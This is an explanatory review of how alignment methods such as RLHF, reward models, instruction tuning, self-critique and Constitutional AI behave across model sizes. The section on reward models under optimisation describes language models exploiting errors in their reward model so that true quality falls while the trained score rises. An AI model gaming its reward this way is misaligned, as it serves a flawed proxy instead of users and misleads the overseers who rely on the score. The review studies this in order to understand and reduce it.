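Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a base-sized RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks after every 10,000 updates. It fell as pretraining went on, although pretraining used no data from those tasks. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the comparison between model sizes, because only the amount of pretraining changed.

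The evidence on model size is less clear. Aghajanyan and colleagues didn't have the resources to train one kind of model at many sizes, so they compared existing models that differed in training as well as size. Larger models generally had lower intrinsic dimensions. But with a simpler version of the measure, which doesn't let the model rescale each layer separately, the large BERT had a higher intrinsic dimension than the base one on the sentence task (2,493 against 1,861). The 90% target is also lenient for a yes-or-no question, where guessing gets at least half of the answers right.

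### Tests on preferences

In Askell and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of one kind of pretraining for preference learning depended on model size. They added a stage called preference-model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learned from millions of pairs of better and worse texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The worse Wikipedia texts were suspected vandalism that editors had reverted. The researchers then fine-tuned models of each size on small sets of pairs from seven tests, which covered summaries, common sense and ethics.

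With 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly improved models above about 1B parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones, so a researcher who tried it on a 200M model would have had good reason to drop it. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, though less.

The extra data helped more when it trained the model to match text A with the label "good" and text B with the label "bad" than when it trained the model to rank A above B. On average, labels gave about 5% better accuracy than ranking after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2% better after fine-tuning on 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned one detailed ranking must partly unlearn it when new comparisons reflect different priorities. Pretraining seems to help by giving the model distinctions it can use, but it can make fine-tuning harder if it also fixes how much each distinction counts.

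To measure the trade-off between model size and human comparisons more directly, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160M to 13B parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, making a model ten times larger, or 3.3 doublings, would add about 6 points. Getting the same gain from data would take about 5.4 doublings, or 43 times as many comparisons, which is somewhat less than the Python estimate.

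The figure of 43 is rough because the amount of data in the experiment varied only eightfold. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on their own conversational data rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both dataset size and model size. The trends were more complicated on some other data, including the summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues.

If the gains from model size and more data add up, each comparison is worth more to a large model only in the sense that it needs fewer of them to reach a given accuracy; doubling the data again improves large and small models by the same number of points. All of these reward models were pretrained, so the experiment shows the effect of size on pretrained models, but not how much worse a network without pretraining would have done.

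### Disagreement between labellers

Even a very good reward model can't predict a choice on which people are divided. When Stiennon and colleagues applied their reward models to news summaries, the 6.7B model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

The reward model may still have had room to improve, because a perfect one can agree with labellers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose a fraction p of labellers, more than half, prefer summary A. Two labellers chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a perfect reward model, which always picks the majority's choice, agrees with a random labeller with probability p. If every pair of summaries divided people equally sharply, 66.9% agreement between labellers would imply that p is 79%. If people were unanimous about some pairs and split evenly on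 the rest, a perfect reward model would score only 66.9%. The highest possible score is therefore between 67% and 79%, and a larger model or more comparisons can't raise it, though better instructions for labellers might.

Comparisons also get harder as models improve. Bai and colleagues' reward model predicted 74% of choices between outputs from their early models, but 67% of choices between outputs from models trained with RLHF.

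### Reward models under optimisation

Training a language model too hard against a reward model makes its outputs worse, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries. To study this without collecting new judgments, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained language models against one reward model and scored the results with the other. The scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out reward model gave lower scores, which suggests that the language models were exploiting errors in the reward model they were trained against.

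Bai and colleagues repeated the test at seven sizes from 13M to 52B parameters and found that larger reward models were more robust. When they trained small language models against equally small reward models, the 52B reward model eventually gave the outputs low scores. But this test misses any mistake that both halves of the data share. It may also put the small language models at a disadvantage, because the reward models were trained almost entirely on comparisons between outputs of 52B models, which were unlike what the small models wrote.

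Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, so they could measure true quality as often as they liked. They kept the language model at 1.2B parameters, used 90,000 training examples, and varied the size of the reward model it trained against. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

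R(d) = d × (a − b log d),

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). Quality rises at first, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and then falls. Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same a for every size of reward model, while b changed smoothly with size.

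When b is smaller, quality peaks later and higher. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, quality peaks at d = 4.5 with a score of 1.8. If b is 0.3, it peaks at d = 10.3 with a score of 3.1. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more useful training. Since b changes smoothly with the size of the reward model, Gao and colleagues could also predict the peak score for different sizes. Researchers can therefore learn about large models from a series of small trials, even if any one of them would be misleading.

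Small models may be easier to exploit because they rely on cruder cues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Larger models can still favor length. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, the 6.7B reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

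### Reward models with no human comparisons

If pretraining has already taught a model the relevant distinction, a sentence might be enough to pick it out. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) tried this with CLIP, a type of model pretrained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns images and sentences into lists of numbers, which are similar when the sentence describes the image. The reward was the similarity between a picture of a simulated humanoid robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

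The robot learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It managed hands on hips 64% of the time, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish the arm positions well enough from ordinary standing, and that the robot's rounded feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

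One experiment used rewards from four CLIP models to train an agent to kneel. The success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. But the quality of the rewards, measured against human labels for individual pictures, improved smoothly with model size. An experimenter who had the third-largest model and looked only at success rates would have seen complete failure, even though the rewards were already getting better. The evidence is thin because the experiment covered only one task, with two training runs per model, and one of the researchers judged success. The models also differed in design and training data, not only in size.

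The task's appearance also mattered. With the simulator's original colours and camera angle, training with the largest model produced kneeling only 36% of the time. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and also using a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Pretraining apparently helps only when the task looks enough like the pretraining data. This might partly explain why pretrained image layers helped Ibarz and colleagues so little on Atari games, whose graphics look nothing like photographs.

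Some tasks still need human comparisons, even with CLIP. CLIP scored still pictures, so it could reward a pose but not a movement such as the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught with 900 comparisons. A one-sentence description also leaves out much of what people want from more complicated behaviour.

### Diminishing returns

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) is the largest challenge to the idea that bigger pretrained models get more out of feedback. They applied RLHF to language models of 9B to 200B parameters, mainly on mathematics, programming and science questions. With a 32B reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4% for the 9B model to 1.9% for the 200B model. The gains also shrank with size when they used a different reward model, so the language model becoming too large for its reward model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The larger models presumably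 started with higher scores and had less room to improve, but Hou and colleagues didn't separate this from other causes.

A larger reward model helped a little. Averaged over five tests, the 9B language model scored 50.7 before RLHF, 52.3 after training against a 9B reward model, and 53.5 after training against a 32B one. But the smaller reward model worked better on AlignBench, which Hou and colleagues used to measure general preferences rather than reasoning. They suggest that the larger one may have fitted the noise in people's judgments.

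They also collected more than 200,000 prompts for the language model to practise on. Performance rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward model's scores kept increasing. This is weak evidence about the value of human labels, because the same reward model scored all of the answers and more practice added no new human judgments. When Hou and colleagues gave a reward model more labelled solutions to mathematics problems, its ability to pick good answers improved almost linearly with the number of different problems. Those labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so they were much less noisy than preferences.

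*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) partly supports this account. Increasing the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made performance worse, perhaps because good prompts are scarce. But its improved training methods still produced clear gains on a larger model, so the shrinking benefit that Hou and colleagues saw may depend on the method.

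For the comparisons themselves, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on how fast performance can grow. It is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training allows the language model to move from its starting point. While comparisons are the limiting factor, going from 10,000 to 100,000 of them improves performance by about 12%. Once K is the limiting factor, further comparisons add nothing. The formula fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6B to 4B parameters closely, though a 70B reward model supplied the judgments in place of people.

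## Does alignment training cost large models less than small ones?

Two series of experiments at the AI company Anthropic, on pretrained models from 13M to 52B parameters, suggest that alignment training can harm performance less in large models than in small ones. Results from elsewhere support this less clearly, and some suggest the opposite.

### A prompt and RLHF from 13M to 52B parameters

Askell and colleagues tested a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They looked for an alignment tax with two programming tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, in which a model reads the name and description of a Python function and writes the rest. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse at these tests and the 13B and 52B models noticeably better. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a story passage, the prompt lowered scores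 a little, with no clear trend by size. Fixing the odd spacing and punctuation in Lambada's passages changed scores far more than the prompt did.

Bai and colleagues tested RLHF on seven sets of questions: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), OpenBookQA and the easy and hard parts of ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and Lambada. In the zero-shot tests, where the model saw only the question, RLHF lowered the small models' scores. It raised the scores of the 13B and 52B models on everything except TriviaQA. In the few-shot tests, where the prompt also contained solved examples, these two larger models scored about the same with RLHF as without it.

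RLHF also lowered small models' scores and raised large models' scores on HumanEval, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues call the improvements modest. A prompt with a couple of coding examples raised the 52B model's score slightly more than RLHF did.

So the bonus probably isn't new ability. A raw language model may continue a question with more questions, and either solved examples in the prompt or RLHF can teach it to answer instead. Once the examples have taught it this, RLHF adds little. The absence of a tax in the large models matters more than the bonus, since a developer can get the bonus more easily with a good prompt.

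Larger reward models also lost less accuracy on one goal when training favored another. Bai and colleagues trained reward models to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13M model and by 1.5% in the 52B model.

### The warning in the footnote

In a footnote to these results, Bai and colleagues warn that alignment work on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models". RLHF reduced their smaller models' performance so much that a researcher who tested only those might have abandoned the method.

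Testing several small sizes might not have helped, because scores on some tests jumped as models grew. Bai and colleagues attribute the jumps to their multiple-choice format, which lists the possible answers before the model picks one. This format tends to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. They concede the resulting curves are arguably misleading.

According to another footnote, RLHF may have suited the 52B models best because the feedback came from conversations with them, so size itself may not have caused the difference. The small models had also been trained to imitate the predictions of a prompted 52B model before RLHF began. A developer aligning a small model could collect feedback on that model's own outputs, which might reduce the loss in performance.

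### Forgetting and confusion

Bai and colleagues expected that part of the explanation was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They cite Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022). *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises that work as reporting that pretrained models forget less as they get larger, possibly because their internal representations become closer to orthogonal (at right angles to each other).

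A model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, which we can think of as a direction in a space with many dimensions. When training changes how a layer responds to one direction, the layer's response to another direction changes in proportion to how much the two overlap. Skills that rely on directions at right angles therefore don't interfere. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.044 in Askell and colleagues' 13M model (512 dimensions) and 0.011 in their 52B model (8,192 dimensions).

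Larger models' extra capacity can't fully explain why they forget less. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports an earlier finding that size reduces forgetting only in pretrained models, not in models trained from scratch. If that's right, pretraining must organise the representations in a way that makes the extra capacity useful.

Askell and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation for their own result, which is that the prompt confused the small models. Forgetting can't explain that result, because a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters. A method can therefore harm small models and help large ones without causing forgetting. RLHF might do the same if a small model learns to imitate an assistant without learning when to do so.

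Bai and colleagues did find a change that doesn't depend on how a test words its questions. After RLHF, models were worse at predicting the text of answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, though better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. The researchers think the worse predictions most likely come from training towards a different goal. The models haven't necessarily lost a useful skill.

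### InstructGPT's losses at 175B

Ouyang and colleagues published test scores for GPT-3 and for their RLHF models at three sizes, so we can calculate how much the training changed the scores at each size. The table shows these changes in points out of 100 on zero-shot tests. The last column shows the final version of InstructGPT, whose training also included ordinary pretraining text.

| Test | 1.3B | 6B | 175B | 175B with pretraining text |
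|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 | −4.5 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 | −12.3 |
| QuAC, questions in conversation | −3.1 | −0.6 | −8.0 | −1.0 |
| French to English | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −4.6 |
| HellaSwag, continuations | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 | +2.6 |
| RTE, logical implication | −4.7 | +9.1 | +14.1 | +10.5 |
| SST, positive or negative | +22.5 | +20.4 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
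| WSC, pronouns | +9.6 | +1.9 | −5.7 | −0.9 |

When RLHF training left out the pretraining text, the largest model lost the most on all four tests that require a written answer. GPT-3's score on SQuADv2 rose from 52 at 1.3B to 64 at 175B, while the RLHF models scored 45 and 44, so RLHF removed all the benefit of the larger size. A researcher who had only the 1.3B model would have expected a loss of about 7 points at 175B, but the actual loss was 21. Bai and colleagues warned about the opposite mistake, which is to overestimate a large model's loss from a small model's results.

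The other four tests, in which the model chooses between fixed answers, show no common pattern. RTE has only 277 questions and WSC 104, so some of their differences may be due to chance. On SST, the small models gained most because GPT-3 at those sizes did badly without examples.

The two teams mostly used different kinds of test, which may explain part of the disagreement. Most of Bai and colleagues' questions were multiple choice, and the large models' one failure was on TriviaQA, which requires a written answer. SQuADv2 and DROP are strict about wording because they score an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer. For example, one DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is also correct but would earn only about half marks. An assistant that has learned to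 answer in full sentences would therefore lose points even if it knew as much as before.

We can check this with the few-shot tests, where the examples show how short the answers should be. A 175B model trained only on the contractors' written answers scored 11.7 points below GPT-3 on DROP without examples and 0.6 points above it with them, so its apparent loss came almost entirely from the format of its answers. For the 175B model trained with RLHF but no pretraining text, examples narrowed the gap with GPT-3 from 14.5 points to 7.5 on DROP, but only from 20.6 to 17.8 on SQuADv2. Either this model had lost some reading ability, or it had become worse at following examples, which would also be a real loss.

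### Reducing the tax

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by giving the model some of its old training during RLHF. The quantity to maximise became

(reward − drift penalty) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text),

where γ sets how much the old task counts. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning attempts and set γ to 27.8. They chose γ using SQuADv2 and DROP, so the improvement on those two tests may be a little flattering. Labellers liked the resulting models about as much. In the few-shot tests, the 175B model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and trailed it by 1.9 points on DROP and 3.2 on translation.

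Ouyang and colleagues raised the drift penalty to 100 times its usual value in the 1.3B model, but this greatly reduced the reward and still didn't eliminate the losses. The penalty compares the new and old models on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it does little to protect skills those prompts don't require.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied the problem in OpenLLaMA-3B. They first trained the model to follow instructions, then repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the answers that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. The alignment tax therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the model, so two studies that stop at different points can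 easily report different results.

The best remedy they found was to average the models from before and after RLHF:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where θ₀ and θ are the two lists of parameters and α is between 0 and 1. For a given reward, averaging preserved more ability than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early and penalising changes to the parameters. It also did better than mixing in pretraining text on two of three groups of tests. Lin and colleagues point out that their pretraining sample covered only about 0.03% of the original data, so it probably missed material that some skills depend on.

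Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the test scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that these layers handle basic features of language that both kinds of task can use. Averaging also gave a good trade-off in a 7B model. A tax at 3B is compatible with the results of Bai and colleagues, who found a bonus at 13B. Lin and colleagues didn't test models that large.

### Does size protect against forgetting?

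Studies of fine-tuning in general conflict. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that fine-tuning could undo up to 80% of the progress that small models had made in pretraining, while larger models kept more. Making pretraining text 1% of the fine-tuning data reduced the forgetting, which fits the experience of Ouyang and colleagues. But *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study of language models between 1B and 7B in which forgetting got worse with size. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the trade-off between learning a new task and keeping earlier abilities did not change with size. Its larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size, supervised fine-tuning to high accuracy on science questions substantially lowered scores on earlier tests.

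*A Deafening Silence* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the disagreement. In the Pythia family of language models, forgetting, measured as the rise in prediction error, fell from 3.1 nats at 160M parameters to 0.10 at 12B. A rise of 3.1 nats means the model gives the right next token about 1/22 of the probability it did before, while a rise of 0.10 means about 10% less. The paper attributes the difference to the amount of fine-tuning per parameter. With the same data, a large model gets much less training relative to its size, and the large models forgot more when they were trained for longer.

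The same problem affects the experiments by Bai and colleagues. Before RLHF, they trained every model on 350 million tokens of the prompted 52B model's predictions. That is about 27 tokens per parameter for the 13M model and less than 0.01 for the 52B model. If forgetting depends on this ratio, the large models may have avoided the alignment tax partly because they had so little alignment training for their size. A developer who needs only a fixed amount of alignment data would still benefit, but the advantage could disappear with more alignment training.

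The broadest recent comparison is *CapTrack* (2026), which measured forgetting after post-training, the stage that includes alignment training. It found no consistent relationship between forgetting and model size for most abilities, though small models lost more of their ability to cite sources. It concludes that forgetting depends mainly on the combination of training goal, data and ability tested. Because it pools models from different families, it is weaker evidence about size than a series like that of Bai and colleagues, but it covers many more abilities and newer models.

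### The safety tax in reasoning models

Since 2025, researchers have studied the tax in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues (2025) with showing that safety training can damage this reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training, which is a negative method effect.

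*ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training a model to reason can also make it less safe, and that the further safety training needed to fix this then weakens its reasoning. Earlier remedies often taught the model to copy safe answers and reasoning from a larger teacher. *ThinkSafe* instead steers the model towards refusing harmful requests and trains it on its own resulting answers. In a 0.6B Qwen3 model, this produced better safety than a standard reinforcement learning method, with comparable reasoning. Because the comparison is with another safety method, it doesn't show that the safety training left reasoning unharmed. But it suggests that very small models can do reasonably well with training data that suits them, which makes the 52B feedback that Bai and colleagues used look like a more serious flaw in their test of small models.

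The alignment tax hasn't vanished, since researchers were still proposing remedies for it in 2026. On the general tests of 2022, large models either showed no tax or showed one that could mostly be repaired. The tax now appears in long chains of reasoning, which the earlier models weren't trained to produce, so we can't tell whether it shifted to reasoning or would have appeared there in earlier models too. It is also unclear whether the tax is smaller for larger reasoning models, because measuring the safety tax at one model size doesn't show how it changes with size.

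## Which methods fail because the small model lacks an ability they need?

An alignment method can fail on a small model because it requires an ability the model lacks. For example, a model can't benefit from written feedback it can't follow, or improve by criticising its own answers if it can't spot mistakes. When a trial of such a method fails, the cause may be the model's limited ability, and the method may still be a good one.

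### Following written feedback

A written comment can give a model more information than a comparison can, because it can explain what is wrong with a summary and how to fix it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wanted to train models on such comments, so in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* they first tested whether models could act on them. A program generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words, with instructions to remove up to three particular ones. A model succeeded only if its revision exactly matched the correct sentence. The table shows the percentage of exact matches. The model sizes are outside estimates, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed them.

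| Model | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 38.5 |
| InstructGPT | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 35.6 |

A researcher with only the two smallest GPT-3 models would have seen almost total failure at both sizes. Each result has a standard error of 0.3 points, so a model nearly four times larger would have seemed no better. A line through the two results, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts a success rate of about 1.5% at 175B. The researcher would probably have concluded that language models can't use written feedback and that making them bigger doesn't help. The 6.7B result would have been a reason to keep going. (The strict scoring may also have hidden some progress, since removing two words out of three earned nothing.)

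To see what this does to a trial of a whole method, suppose that a model uses feedback correctly a fraction u of the time. Its answer improves by v points when it does, and gets worse by h points when it botches the revision. The method effect is then

E = u × v − (1 − u) × h.

With invented values of v = 10 and h = 1, a model that uses feedback correctly 1% of the time loses 0.9 points, while one that does so 38.5% of the time gains 3.2. The feedback is equally good in both cases. We would learn almost nothing about v from a trial with the first model, and we would want to know v before dropping the method.

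Scheurer and colleagues then tested their full method with 175B models only. InstructGPT summarised 100 Reddit posts, the researchers wrote feedback on each summary, and InstructGPT used the feedback to write twenty revisions. A separate model picked the revision most similar to the feedback. Evaluators preferred these revisions to the original summaries 67% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions, and evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time.

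That is a striking result for 100 pieces of feedback, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries already reached 44%. When evaluators compared the two fine-tuned models directly, they preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, so its advantage could be due to chance. The count of 100 also excludes the far larger number of human judgments used to train InstructGPT, which wrote both the summaries and the revisions.

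### Learning to follow instructions

If small models can't follow instructions, an obvious remedy is to train them to. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) studied instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions in the hope that it will follow instructions for other kinds of task. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, grouped them by type of task, and held out whole types for testing. LaMDA-PT, a model with 137B parameters, improved substantially on most of the tests.

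Wei and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning experiment at five model sizes. Tuning helped the 68B and 137B models a lot but made the 422M, 2B and 8B models worse at the held-out tasks. Testing only the three small models would not have revealed that the effect reverses at larger sizes, even though the 8B model is 19 times the size of the smallest. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

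Capacity can't be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment by Mishra and colleagues in which a 140M model, a third the size of their smallest, got better at unseen tasks after training on instructions. Mishra and colleagues also gave the model solved examples, which probably made the tasks easier to recognise. Wei and colleagues also cite Sanh and colleagues, who improved an 11B model without such examples. This is weaker evidence against a size threshold, because Wei and colleagues tested no models between 8B and 68B.

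The best counterexample may be the 1.3B InstructGPT model, whose outputs labellers preferred to those of the original 175B GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues trained and judged it on similar requests, while Wei and colleagues trained their models on academic datasets converted into instructions and tested them on new types of task, which is harder. So a 1.3B model can learn to follow the kinds of instruction that people commonly give, even though Wei and colleagues' 2B and 8B models failed to generalise from the academic tasks.

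The amount of training may have mattered too. Every model in the series received 30,000 updates on 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. That is 0.58 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 0.002 for the largest. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) attributed much of small models' forgetting to this kind of imbalance. Wei and colleagues found in a separate experiment that results on held-out tasks kept improving as they added types of training task, up to the maximum of seven they tried. They didn't test whether more variety would have turned the small models' losses into gains.

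### Criticising an answer

Criticism is harder than removing a listed word, because the model has to find the fault itself. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models to summarise one aspect of a passage, criticise such summaries and revise them. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

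They tested whether criticisms from their best model helped people find faults in summaries. Labellers worked either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms, and found about 50% more faults with the criticisms. Because labellers might have accepted bad criticisms, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The summary's author considered about the same share of the labellers' criticisms valid in both cases (71% with help, 73% without).

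This experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show how the benefit to people depends on model size. To study the effect of size, Saunders and colleagues had five models criticise their own summaries. Labellers rated the more capable models' criticisms as helpful more often, even though those models wrote better summaries, whose faults were harder to find. When the models revised their summaries, the larger ones improved them and the smaller ones made little or no improvement. Normally a model kept its original summary if it judged the revision worse. Without that safeguard, the small models were exceptionally bad at revising in response to criticism, as the formula above predicts when u is small and h isn't zero.

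Criticism didn't help small models, and even in large ones, revising after a criticism seemed to beat revising directly only if the model wrote several criticisms and picked the one it rated most helpful. That takes more computing, and using the extra computing for several direct revisions appeared to work better. Criticism may therefore be more useful for helping people, who can't quickly read eight revisions and check each against a long passage.

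Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up as models improved. Even their large models seemed to detect problems that they didn't put into words. A model that writes poor criticism may therefore have more of the necessary knowledge than its criticism suggests, and better training might bring it out at the same size. (Debate relies on criticism as well, but there the critic is an opponent with a reason to find faults.)

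### Applying written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) followed up the RLHF study by Bai, Jones and colleagues with a method that needs no human labels for harmfulness. People write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and the model applies them. The experiments used 16.

Training has two stages. The first starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless, and prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For instance, when asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle. It wrote that getting into someone else's wifi was an invasion of privacy, and when asked to revise its answer, it advised against doing so. The researchers repeated this up to four times per prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised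 answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model, given a principle, judges which is less harmful. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these AI judgments, mixed them with 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, and used the combined data for ordinary RLHF. At 52B parameters, crowdworkers found the final model less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm, at the same level of helpfulness. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models trained on human judgments of harm, because earlier labellers had tended to reward evasive answers, while the researchers told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer answers that explained the objection.

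The second stage only works if the judging model can apply a principle correctly. Bai and colleagues tested this ability on 438 pairs of answers in which one was meant to be more helpful, honest or harmless. Larger models picked the right answer more often, and their accuracy improved significantly when they wrote out their reasoning first. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would do about as well as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human judgments. A small model used as its own judge would have supplied much less accurate labels, making the method look worse.

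The first stage doesn't fit the pattern. Bai and colleagues compared revisions that followed a written criticism with revisions that the model wrote directly, scoring both with a 52B reward model trained on human judgments of harm. Writing the criticism first made the small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for the large ones, so someone who had tested only small models would have overrated this step.

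This may be partly because criticism didn't have to be accurate to be useful. The researchers found many of the 52B model's criticisms wrong or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. A model can make most harmful answers safer by declining to help, whereas no stock response will correct a mistake in a summary. Perhaps a criticism helps a small model by restating the purpose of the revision, which a large model can follow without that help. The ability to criticise well seems to matter mainly when the revision depends on the details of the criticism.

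The researchers also found that a few worked examples in the prompt could make up for one missing ability. Without the examples, models sometimes lost track of the task and wrote a revision when asked for a criticism, or the reverse. This fix didn't require a larger model or further training.

### Constitutional AI in an 8B model

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the method on Meta's Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as the 52B model. After basic training in following instructions, the model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful prompts, and Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the results. Zhang then trained it on 5,000 comparisons between its answers, using a technique that doesn't need a separate reward model.

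The model gave harmful answers to 42% of a set of harmful requests, down from 71%. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn of each conversation, where the score dropped by one point. The model also tended to end its answers by repeating the same polite sentences, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revised answers used to train it.

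Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because it tested only one size. The training data also had an obvious flaw, and Zhang's proposed fix, removing the emojis before fine-tuning, was not tested. Large models can overlearn phrases too. When Bai and colleagues trained their 52B models for too long, the models started telling most people who sent harmful prompts that they were valued and cared for, though this is a milder fault than endless repetition.

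The result is also weak evidence that an 8B model can carry out the whole method. GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model, made the comparisons in the second stage, so the 8B model never had to judge answers against a principle. Zhang compares only the starting model with the final one, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the 8B model's own criticisms and how much from GPT-4o's judgments. The experiment does show that an 8B model could write revisions good enough for a procedure that worked.

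In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a 0.6B model became safer by training on its own answers, without having to write any criticism. This is another reason to doubt that only large models can improve themselves. At least for learning to refuse, a small model may not need the ability to write criticism that Constitutional AI assumes.

### Avoiding bias on request

The simplest of these methods is to ask the model to behave better. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) describe an early failure, in which Zhao and colleagues gave ethical advice to RoBERTa-large, a model with 345M parameters, and its answers became no less biased. Ganguli and colleagues tested eight sizes of model from 810M to 175B parameters, all trained with RLHF. They asked each model questions with no added request, with a request to avoid bias, and with a request to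 think first about how to avoid it. They concluded that the ability to correct bias when asked appears at 22B.

The BBQ test describes situations without giving enough information to answer the question. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone, when the right answer is that we can't tell. Asking the 175B-parameter model to avoid stereotypes reduced its bias score by about 43%, and asking it to think first as well brought the total reduction to about 84%.

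Below 22B, the bias score was already close to zero without any request to avoid bias. The small models therefore had little bias to reduce, and these figures don't show that they were unable to correct themselves. They gave more wrong answers than the large models, but their mistakes didn't lean towards stereotypes. The method's effect grew with model size largely because the bias did, as happened with the toxicity that Askell and colleagues measured.

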